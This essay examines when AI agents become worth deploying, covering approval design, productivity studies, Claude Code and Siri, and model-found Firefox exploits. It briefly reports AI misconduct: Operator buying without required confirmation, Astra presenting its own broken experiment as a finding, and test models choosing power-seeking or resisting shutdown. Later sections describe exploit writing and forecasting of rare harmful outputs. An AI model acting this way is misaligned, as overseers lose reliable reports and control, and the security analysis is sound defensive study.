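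Approval steps should work the same way. Rabanser and colleagues also mention a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's required confirmation. If the agent decides when to ask for approval, it can mistakenly fail to ask. The payment software should instead block a purchase until the user approves it, and should show the actual item and price, since the agent's summary could be wrong.

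An agent that asked for approval of every action would waste much of the time it saves. If it takes 50 actions and two of them can't be undone, asking about all 50 might take most of an hour, and the user may start approving them without reading. Asking about only those two takes a couple of minutes. The other 48 just need a reliable way to reverse them, such as a copy of the files or a recent, tested backup.

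Users can often make an action reversible by adding a stage before it takes effect. An agent can write an email as a draft, change a copy of a database, or propose an edit to a program for someone to merge later. Meyerson and colleagues point out that splitting a task into small steps can also limit harm, because each agent needs access only to the information and tools for its own step.

Some failures involve no action that software could block. Rabanser and colleagues report that a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, which would cause harm when a business followed it. A city could reduce that risk by having the chatbot quote official guidance and sending unusual legal questions to city staff.

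### How much do current models help in real work?

Field evidence so far shows that models can save time on real work well before they can do it unaided, though it is hard to measure how much.

Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades them by the standards it uses for its employees. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

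Some of the failures took expertise to notice. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing, and someone who read only the conclusion might have believed it.

A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models, including newer ones, and found that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's general index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did meet the contractor standard at analysing a data centre.

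These tests measure whether a model could take over a task completely, but a model can save a user time without doing that. Whether a draft that meets two-thirds of the requirements is a good start depends on how long the rest takes to fix. The October test also left out one simple task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Charts take little time to check, so the break-even rule requires only a low success rate for them.

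Progress on the Remote Labor Index has been fast. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). In November, Anthropic announced a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

If a project would take a freelancer 20 hours and a failed attempt is worthless, an agent with a 16.1% success rate is worth using only if the client spends less than about three hours running it and checking its work. At 41.3%, the limit rises to about eight hours. Many clients could judge a finished animation or floor plan in far less time, though hidden faults such as GPT-5.5's fake rendering would take longer to find. By this measure, agents became worth using for some freelance work while they were still failing at most of it.

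In the best-known trial of AI assistance, run between February and June 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task in their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the models available then were much weaker than today's, but it is still a reminder that prompting a model and correcting its work can take more time than the model saves.

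METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero.

The true saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were often missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other problems also made the estimates less certain. For example, it was hard to time developers who worked on something else while an agent was running.

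People's own estimates of the benefit are higher. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt figures that large, and its first trial had already shown that developers can misjudge their own speed.

In a November 2026 pilot study, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR avoided the problem of missing tasks by giving all participants the same task. They had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

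That is a large gain from changing models, but it comes from a single task with an easily measured result. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Epoch AI's results suggest that work that is harder to measure may benefit less.

### Do people check less as a model improves?

It makes sense to check less once a model is reliable enough. In the running example, suppose that asking the model takes one of the 15 minutes and checking its answer takes the other 14. If a missed failure wastes 10 hours, checking saves time on average until the model's success rate passes about 97%. If a missed failure wastes 100 hours, that threshold rises to about 99.7%. The risk is that people cut back too early, or that they keep checking but stop noticing mistakes.

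Experiments on other kinds of work suggest that this risk is real. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and other psychologists asked people to search cluttered images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters advised by a better AI system put in less effort and judged job applications less accurately than recruiters advised by a worse one.

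A better model can still be safer overall. If reviewers of AI work behaved like the people in Wolfe's experiment, cutting the model's failure rate from 50% to 1% would reduce the failures they miss from 3.5% of tasks to 0.3%. That is about a 12-fold reduction, compared with a 50-fold reduction in the model's failures. But if people respond to the better model by giving it work in which mistakes do 20 times as much damage, the expected damage goes up.

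Direct evidence about today's language models is thinner. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists had sent to ChatGPT. They asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed more expertise, which suggests they were choosing where to look more closely. But the study, which OpenAI staff helped to write, can't show how often the scientists checked an answer without telling ChatGPT, or whether they checked less as the models improved.

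A team can test its reviewers by occasionally slipping known mistakes into the work they check, much as airports add images of weapons to the X-ray pictures their screeners see. If reviewers miss 30 out of 100 planted mistakes, the team should use 30% in the break-even rule instead of the 10% it may have assumed. For the 60-minute task where each missed failure wastes 10 hours, this raises the break-even success rate from 61% to 80%.

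## Should a product be designed for today's model or for the next one?

A product can take months to build, and by then a better model may be available. A company that designs for today's model risks a rival doing the same job better with a simpler product and a newer model. But if it designs for the next model and the improvement comes late, it may have nothing to sell. A sensible compromise is to design with the next model in mind but sell only what already works.

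### The history of Claude Code

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, is the best-known case of a product designed for the next model. Its creator, Boris Cherny, describes how it began in Y Combinator's interview *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* (2026, transcribed by Versolexis). In September 2024 he wrote a small chat program for the terminal, a window where programmers type commands, and let a Claude model run commands of its own. When he asked what music was playing, the model wrote a script that looked it up in the music player, which Cherny hadn't known it could do.

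The model was still bad at programming. Anthropic's engineers used the tool mostly for routine jobs such as operating Git, which keeps track of changes to code. Cherny thinks the first programming task they gave it was writing tests, where a mistake did less harm. Claude Code wrote perhaps 10% of Cherny's code when Anthropic released it in February 2025.

By the end of 2025, Claude Code was writing all of Cherny's code. In a December 2025 post that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes, Cherny recalls that a year earlier Claude had worked for only seconds or minutes at a time, with "early signs" that it might become broadly useful for programming. In the 30 days before the post, Claude Code had written every line of the 259 sets of changes he completed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*, reports that by June 2026 Cherny hadn't written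 any code by hand for about eight months.

These figures are rough. Cherny elsewhere dates the change to the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out only six and a half months before the June remark. The share of code an agent writes also doesn't measure how often the agent succeeds, because a programmer can correct the code or have the agent try again until the code is right.

Cherny advises company founders to build for the model that will exist in six months. They should look for tasks that models do badly today and expect the next models to do better, or a competitor who does so will overtake them. An early release also shows a company what its users want. For example, Anthropic's engineers began writing notes for the model to read, and Claude Code now has a standard file for such notes.

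### When did coding agents become dependable?

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) describes having to correct early versions of Claude Code so often that they didn't clearly save time. With Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the first result was usually right. OpenAI's Codex agent improved in much the same way that month with GPT-5.1.

*2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) describes both models as only modest improvements on earlier ones, but a modest improvement can be enough to make a product start working. The break-even rule helps explain why, since a small rise in the success rate can turn a loss of time into a saving.

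Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, gives the same date, though partly by quoting Willison. Willison has since identified two more thresholds.

| Date | What began to work for Willison | Examples of models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Everyday programming with an agent | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 |
| June to July 2026 | Solving a problem by persistent effort, given a goal and the right tools | Claude Fable 5 |
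| September to October 2026 | Making 3D models and enjoyable games | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |

The last threshold shows how quickly a judgment about models can go out of date. In August 2026 Willison asked Fable 5 for a game about a raccoon heist, and the game played badly. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra made a better version, but it became dull after 90 seconds. In a talk on 25 September, Willison reassured the audience that people still had a role in making games fun. Within a month, Opus 5.5, which had come out three days before the talk, had spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing another of his games and made it very entertaining.

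These thresholds are one skilled user's impressions, and they may come earlier or later for other people. Willison hadn't decided by late November whether Claude Fable 5.2 marked another one.

### How much can change in six months?

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much a model might improve in six months. In late 2026 the 50% horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table applies that rate to a task of fixed length, using METR's formula for how success rates fall as tasks get longer. The lower figure in each range is based on the gradual decline METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, and the higher figure on the steeper one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

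| Success rate today | Success rate in six months | Success rate in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17–26% | 27–53% |
| 50% | 65–76% | 77–91% |
| 90% | 94–97% | 97–99% |

If an ability works half the time today, it could become useful within six months. If it works 10% of the time, the next model will probably still fail at it more than half the time, and a company should plan to wait a year or more.

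Real progress will be less even than the table suggests. It comes in jumps when developers release new models, and it may be slower outside software. Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so setting a launch date based on a forecast is risky.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave a reason for caution in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A truck drove itself on the road in a 1986 demonstration. Around 2014, a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, drove Karpathy around Palo Alto faultlessly. He thought a finished product was close, but it took many more years.

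Karpathy calls the work in between a "march of nines". Raising reliability from 90% to 99% adds one nine, and raising it to 99.9% adds another. Each nine removes 90% of the remaining failures and takes about as much work as the one before. In five years at Tesla, Karpathy's team gained two or three nines.

Patel objected that language models already have much of the general understanding that self-driving teams had to build, and that software is far cheaper to copy than cars. Karpathy agreed that software can spread faster but doubted that the models' understanding was reliable enough. Programming errors can also do serious harm, since one mistake might expose millions of people's personal data.

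Karpathy soon became much more positive about coding agents. In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* calls his change of view a dramatic reversal. Because he had been a sceptic, it is good evidence that deciding in October to wait for dependable coding agents would have been a mistake.

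But it doesn't refute the march of nines. A programmer who reads and tests an agent's code can benefit from an agent that is right 80% or 90% of the time, while a driverless car needs many more nines. Under the table's assumptions, going from 90% to 99% would take one to two years, as would each further nine. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved less than accuracy, which is another reason not to expect the later nines quickly.

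So the choice depends on how many nines of reliability the product needs. If customers can easily check the work, a company can reasonably build on an ability that is still unreliable. If the product has to act alone and mistakes are serious, one better model is unlikely to make it reliable enough.

Karpathy's own education company, Eureka, is an example of a more cautious plan. He wants to build an AI tutor as good as the best human ones, but in October 2025 he thought the models weren't good enough yet. In the meantime, he was building a conventional course, using AI to help prepare the material.

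### Will better models be worth the cost?

The AI researcher Colin Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, compares language models with airliners. Airliners grew faster and larger for decades, and in the mid-1960s Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner, while the 747 was secondary. About sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747, because supersonic flight was too loud and expensive to be worth the time it saved.

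Raffel suspects language models could go the same way. The cost of training the best models has been growing about fivefold a year, and models are already good enough for many tasks. When Willison asked Fable to fix a small display fault, it built its own system for taking screenshots before changing two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

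If Raffel is right, companies should spend less time waiting for better models and more time building good systems around the ones they have. But a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If running costs fell at that rate, a task that costs $8 today would cost $1 in two years. A product too expensive to run on today's best model could then become profitable even if the best model never improved.

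Models also kept improving after Raffel wrote in July 2026. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, more than doubled between then and November. This suggests that the slowdown hadn't begun, though it doesn't show that customers will pay for every improvement.

### Are the success stories typical?

Claude Code's success is weak evidence of how often such bets succeed. Interviewers seek out Cherny because the product worked, and few people hear about products built for a model ability that never arrived. Cherny, whose own record is mixed, estimates that half of these ideas are bad. A year before the Y Combinator interview, Cherny would have expected something to replace the terminal version of Claude Code within three months, but it is still in use.

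Anthropic also had an advantage over most product builders, who depend on other companies to improve the models they use. It trains its own models, so it could help bring about the improvement it was betting on. It had long been trying to make its models good at programming, and the Claude Code team regularly discusses with Anthropic's researchers what the next models should be able to do.

Ramp, a company that makes payment cards and expense software, doesn't have that control but still designs for future models. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, its chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, says that Ramp builds for three to six months ahead, because a product designed for today's model may be too late by the time it ships. He adds that the product also has to work today, or Ramp won't have a business. Anthropic published the interview on its own website, where it is unlikely to feature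 customers for whom this approach failed.

### A bet that lost: Apple's Siri

Apple made a similar bet with its voice assistant, Siri, and lost. In June 2024 it presented a new version that would draw on users' personal data, control apps and understand what was on the screen. According to a Bloomberg report republished by TechCentral, Apple showed a video mock-up and had only a barely working prototype. Apple then advertised the features as a main reason to buy the iPhone 16.

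In March 2025 Apple postponed the Siri features. A senior Siri manager had told staff that they worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Willison (2025). At that rate, someone who made ten requests a day would have had two or three failures, and might not have noticed a wrong answer about an appointment until it was too late.

Apple first tried to add the new abilities to the old Siri. MacTechNews' *Apple erklärt* reports that this version worked inside the company, but not well enough, so Apple chose to rebuild Siri completely. Holt (2026), in *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate*, dates the release to September 2026, more than two years after the announcement. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, praised the new Siri after a month with a test version.

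By then Apple had agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit over the advertising. Customers would get $25 to $95 each, and Apple admitted no wrongdoing (Washington Examiner, *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities*, 2026). Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, points out that $25 is little consolation to someone who paid more than $800 for a phone because of features that never came. By the time Apple delayed the features, many buyers no longer had an old phone to go back to.

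A supporter of designing ahead could reply that Apple's mistake was advertising the features, not working on them early. That is a good answer to the lawsuit, since a company can prepare for an ability without promising it to anyone. But it doesn't address the delay, which left Apple with wasted work on a version it abandoned. A phone company also needs new features to advertise every year, which pressures it to announce them before they work.

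Claude Code was useful for routine commands and tests while it was still poor at programming. Buyers who wanted the new Siri had to wait until all of it worked reliably, because Apple had nothing similarly useful to offer them in the meantime.

### Harness code that may soon be unnecessary

Part of a product's harness usually makes up for something the model does badly. It might split a long document into sections or remind the model to run its tests. Cherny says such code can improve performance by perhaps 10% to 20%, but the next model usually wipes out the gain. The Claude Code team adds and removes tools every couple of weeks, and by February 2026 most of the product's code was less than a few months old.

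Keeping old harness code can also make a new model perform worse. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every task, by 80% for its newest models. Examples had helped older models but made the newer ones less inventive. The older models still get the full prompt. Willison also cites OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, in which OpenAI reports that shorter prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% in a sample of coding-agent tests and cut costs by at least a third.

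Cherny's figure of 10% to 20% is too low for some products. On CORE-Bench, for example, changing the harness nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score. A company that had waited for a better model would have missed much of what the existing one could do.

A company can decide whether a fix is worth building by comparing the staff time it takes with the time it will save before a better model arrives. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 tasks a month and each failure takes staff 30 minutes to put right. Code that raises the success rate from 70% to 80% saves 100 hours a month. If writing and later removing the code takes 150 hours, the company recovers that time in six weeks, so the code is worth building if the next big improvement is three months away but not if it is one month away.

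When a new model arrives, the company can run its test tasks with and without the code that works around the old model's weaknesses. If the results are no worse without the code, the company can remove it. This is much easier if engineers have kept each fix separate and noted which weakness it was for.

Some harness code should stay however good the model becomes. Permissions, backups and records of what the agent did limit the damage from any mistake. Other parts help the user. Anthropic removed Claude Code's special search tools because the model could search with ordinary commands, but it kept the file-editing tool, which lets the program show users each change for approval. Anthropic also stopped listing every file the model read, since the model now rarely read the wrong ones. Users complained, and Anthropic added a setting to restore the details.

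### A private set of test tasks

A company needs a set of tasks that today's model fails so that it can notice when an ability becomes dependable. Sengottuvelu wants Ramp's staff to know which problems the current model can't solve, so that they can try them again on the next one. Cherny also has a personal set of tests for new models, and Fable was the first model to pass them all. Once a model passes every test, the set needs harder tasks to show further improvement.

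The tasks should come from customers' actual work, and the company should keep them private so that they don't enter a model's training data. It should run each task several times with every new model. Reading the failures is also useful. Ramp's engineers study individual runs to see whether the agent lacked a tool or information, which they can supply without waiting for a better model.

The company also needs a second set, made up of tasks the product already does well, because a new model can be better on average and still lose an old ability. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team says they run all their tests before switching models to make sure the new one is better.

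Small drops in reliability are hard to detect. A company would need about 430 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 95% to 90%. Large drops on particular tasks are easier to see. If the old model passed a task five times out of five and the new one failed it all five times, the difference is probably not due to chance. Even if both models had a 50% success rate on that task, this result would occur only about once in 1,000 comparisons.

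### Launch thresholds and staged release

A company should set the success rate it needs before it tests the new model, or enthusiasm about the results may lead it to accept a lower one. The break-even rule gives a minimum, and most products will need to exceed it to justify the trouble of switching. The low end of the confidence interval, not just the average, should meet the threshold.

Anthropic also gives new Claude Code features to its employees first and releases them publicly only if enough employees keep using them. This can reveal annoyances that a success rate misses. But Anthropic's staff are unusually skilled with AI, so a feature that suits them may still fail with ordinary customers.

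The company can then give the agent more freedom in stages. For a few weeks, Ramp ran its existing code alongside test-system code that Fable had written, and compared the two. Engineers call this shadow mode, and a mistake at this stage affects nobody.

Anthropic took more than six months to reduce human review of Claude Code's own code. At first, people reviewed every change. Once automated review was catching every known problem in certain files, Anthropic stopped requiring a person to review changes to them. People still review changes to the most critical parts. After an incident, the team adds the changes that caused it to its tests of the automated reviewer. These tests cover only problems that somebody has found, so the automated reviewer may be missing others.

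Anthropic also introduced auto mode gradually. In this mode, a second model checks Claude Code's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Employees began using it in January 2026, and Anthropic released it to the public on 24 March. Wu says auto mode still doesn't catch everything.

The label on an early version should list which tasks fail, roughly how often, and what the customer needs to check, because the word "preview" alone gives customers little information. The company also shouldn't use the preview to sell another product, as Apple did to sell the iPhone 16.

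### An example from first success to launch

Suppose a company that sells bookkeeping software wants an agent to reconcile bank statements by matching each payment to an entry in the customer's accounts. A bookkeeper takes 60 minutes per statement. All the figures in this example are invented.

In January the company collects 100 old statements whose correct results it knows, and runs the best available model five times on each. The model succeeds in 100 of the 500 attempts, or 20%. Staff read the successful attempts and confirm that they are real. The model often loses its place in long statements, so an engineer writes code that splits them by week, and the success rate rises to 35%.

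Under the earlier assumptions, a 35% success rate would rise to between 65% and 84% in a year. That is promising but too uncertain to set a launch date. The company designs the screens that reconciliation will need but doesn't tell customers about the feature. Meanwhile, it releases a simpler feature that finds payments a customer may have made twice, which the model already does well.

Next, the company sets a threshold for the agent's success rate. Checking the agent's work takes 10 minutes, the check misses 5% of failures, and each missed failure adds 600 minutes. By the break-even rule, the agent saves time if its success rate is above 43%. The company wants to cut the average time per statement to 30 minutes, which requires a success rate of 77%.

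A new model in June scores 58%, so the company waits. Another in December scores 82% with the code that splits statements and 86% without it, perhaps because some matches span two weeks. The 95% confidence interval for the 86% score goes down to about 79%, which is above the threshold. The difference between the two scores may be chance, but the code is no longer needed, so the engineer deletes it.

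The company also tests the new model on finding duplicate payments. On six tasks that involve foreign currencies, the old model passes every time and the new one fails every time. The company keeps the old model for that feature until it can fix the problem.

For the next month the agent runs in shadow mode on 1,000 current statements from customers who have agreed to take part. Bookkeepers work as usual without seeing the agent's results. The agent gets 81% right, slightly less than on the old statements, probably because the current ones are messier. The low end of the confidence interval is still about 79%.

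Fifty customers then try a preview, labeled with a warning that the agent makes a mistake on about one statement in five and that a bookkeeper must check every match before saving it. The company measures how long the checking takes, including time spent correcting mistakes found later. When the average stays below 30 minutes, the company launches the feature for everyone, with the same warning and approval step.

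After the launch, the company considers letting the agent save some matches by itself. It starts with regular payments such as rent and subscriptions, because mistakes there are easy to reverse. If bookkeepers approve 3,000 of these matches in a row without finding an error, the true error rate is probably below 0.1%, provided they were really checking. The company tests this by slipping in some wrong matches. If the bookkeepers catch them, the agent can save regular payments without approval, and a person still approves the rest.

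## How do developers act on early signs of a dangerous ability?

An ability can be dangerous even when it is much too unreliable to sell. A company that sells an AI bookkeeper needs it to succeed on most statements, because customers have to check its work and fix its mistakes, but an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success. Developers therefore have to decide how to respond while the model still fails almost every time.

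### Why one success can be enough

Suppose a model produces a working attack on a piece of software in one in 150 attempts. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 49% chance of at least one success, and 345 attempts raise that to 90%. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. The attack is profitable on average if p is greater than c/G, where G is the attacker's gain from a success.

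Ordinary users usually need a much higher success rate than attackers do for a model to be worth using. If a task takes 60 minutes to do by hand and the model's answer takes 15 minutes to check, a user breaks even at a 25% success rate. An attacker who pays $10 per attempt and would gain $100,000 breaks even at 0.01%, or one success in 10,000 attempts.

Retries also help defenders, who look for security faults in order to fix them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about 1,000 runs of an Anthropic model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old fault that would have let an attacker crash other people's machines. The run that found this fault cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance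 which run would find it.

The argument is weaker when each attempt takes a lot of computing, materials or time. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, no model completed a simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An attempt to make a biological weapon would take materials, laboratory work and weeks of waiting. An attacker couldn't repeat it hundreds of times and might not be able to tell whether it had worked.

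Attempts against a live target can also give the attacker away. If each failure has a probability d of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out, the chance of succeeding first is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of raising the alarm, an attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding before an alarm. If the chance of an alarm is 0.1%, that rises to 91%. Attackers who have their own copy of the software they are targeting can practise on it in private, so the company that runs the model may be the only one able to notice.

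Some attacks allow only one try, for example because a failed attempt leads the target to fix the weakness. The attacker then needs a high success rate on a single attempt, as many products do.

Real attacks often have several stages, but this protects the target less if the attacker can practise each stage separately and keep whatever works. If three stages each succeed 1% of the time, an attacker who has to attempt them all together needs a million attempts on average for one full success, while one who can practise them separately needs only about 300.

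### From two successes to 181

Anthropic's work on Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, shows how quickly a rare success can become a regular one. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security faults in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity faults it fixed in 2025.

Anthropic then tested whether the model could turn such faults into exploits, programs that use a fault to attack a computer. To pass, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target machine. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total.

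The average cost was $2,000 per exploit, although with only two successes the true average could plausibly be anywhere between about $550 and $16,500. The exploits were also crude and worked only in a test setting without some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which limits the damage a malicious web page can do. Firefox's other defences would have stopped these particular attacks.

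Ben Asher and colleagues nevertheless called the result concerning. They wrote on 6 March that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing faults than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage. They thought this gap was unlikely to last very long, and said that if a later model closed it, Anthropic would have to consider further safeguards. They urged software developers to make their programs more secure in the meantime.

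A month later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On a benchmark built from the same test, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. That puts the success rate at 72%, up from below 1%.

Anthropic already had its next model when it warned others in March that they had limited time to prepare. Its staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so the warning was less of a forecast than it appears, although they may not yet have known how good the model was at writing exploits.

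The figure of 181 also makes the new ability look broader than it is. Almost every successful run relied on the same two faults, which Mozilla had since fixed, and the test again left out the sandbox. Across this benchmark and a version without those two faults, Mythos Preview exploited four faults, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

The improvement also showed up in tests on software other than Firefox. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause on a five-level scale. From about 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 reached the third level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

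Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. Developers therefore can't rely on avoiding a dangerous ability by not training for it, and have to look for early signs in any model that is getting better at related work. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training obtained working exploits by asking the model for them and leaving it to run overnight, so an attacker may not need to be an expert.

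### A restricted release, and what Mozilla did with the time

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic wanted them to fix their most important systems before models with similar abilities became widespread.

Anthropic monitors the partners' use but doesn't automatically block their requests, because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. For generally available models, it planned to block requests for clearly malicious work, such as building a computer worm, and most requests to develop exploits. These blocks would also inconvenience some legitimate security researchers.

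Mozilla had already started preparing. After fixing the first faults that Anthropic reported in February, it built its own system that used Opus 4.6 to find more. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how engineers began with small experiments that they watched in real time, then ran many copies of the model in parallel. They also built tools to remove duplicate reports, sort the rest by urgency and track each repair until it reached users.

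When Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it only had to swap the new model into its existing system. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 faults that the new model had found, 180 of them high-severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security faults in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025 and 60 to 70 in each of the previous two months. More than 100 people contributed code. This approach is much like designing a product for the next model, except that the work was useful from the start.

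The number of faults fixed doesn't show how many attacks were prevented, because Mozilla doesn't usually test whether a fault is exploitable, and an attacker generally has to combine several faults to take over a computer. Fixing them all is still sensible, since working out which ones an attacker could use takes time and a wrong answer could leave a dangerous fault in place. Mozilla's engineers also saw in the records of the model's runs that many attempts to escape the sandbox failed because of a design change they had made earlier.

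Few software projects could have responded on this scale. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the faults it had found across all software remained unfixed, partly because people had to confirm each serious report before passing it on. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the period before advanced attack abilities spread as a "defender's window". A project with one volunteer may not be able to do much in that period unless others provide staff.

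### Harmful behaviour too rare to appear in tests

In the Firefox case, one determined user makes many attempts. A similar problem arises when millions of people each make only a few requests of a model, because harmful behaviour too rare for a test to find may occur many times.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate such a risk even if the behaviour never appears in the test. Each request has its own probability of producing the behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sending the same request many times or, with less computation, by checking the probability the model gives to a particular harmful answer.

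Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the researchers studied how these grow as the number of requests increases. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, they expect it to follow

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−b)

where C and b are numbers fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, according to the formula. One request in 10,000 should then have at least a 0.2% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 1.7% chance. A tester who sent 1,000 such requests once each would probably have seen no harmful answers.

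To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

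They also forecast how often models would choose a harmful action, such as seeking power or resisting being switched off, on multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. But the error rose to 14 points on questions where the model had never favoured the harmful choice during the test, which are the questions where developers most need a forecast.

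The method assumes that later requests will resemble those in the test, but real attackers learn from their failures and change their approach. The researchers have not checked it beyond about 1,000 times the size of the test, because generating billions of requests would cost too much. They suggest also applying it to real requests after release, to estimate how much longer a model can stay in use before the risk becomes too high. That would show changes in users' behaviour sooner, though it could still fail to predict a new kind of attack.

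### How far below the danger level should the alarm be?

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published document that sets out which abilities require stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind its first framework, from September 2023, as "if-then". If a model passes a certain level of ability, the company adds stricter protection against misuse and theft.

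Developers have to set the warning threshold below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, because models improve between tests and safeguards take time to build. Suppose a developer tests its models every six months and needs another three months to prepare safeguards. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as it did in late 2026, it grows 5.7-fold in those nine months. If agents become dangerous when they can complete 40-hour tasks, the threshold should be about seven hours. It should be even lower if the tests may not bring out the model's best performance.

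Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured by the scale of a model's training, between current models and a dangerous level. The company dropped the figure in October 2024. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead and thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time.

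The Firefox results show what can happen when a capability improves less smoothly. If Anthropic had planned to act once a model succeeded 10% of the time, it would have had no warning, because Opus 4.6 was far below that rate and Mythos Preview was far above it. The only early sign was two successes, which a short test could easily have missed.

### Showing that an ability is absent

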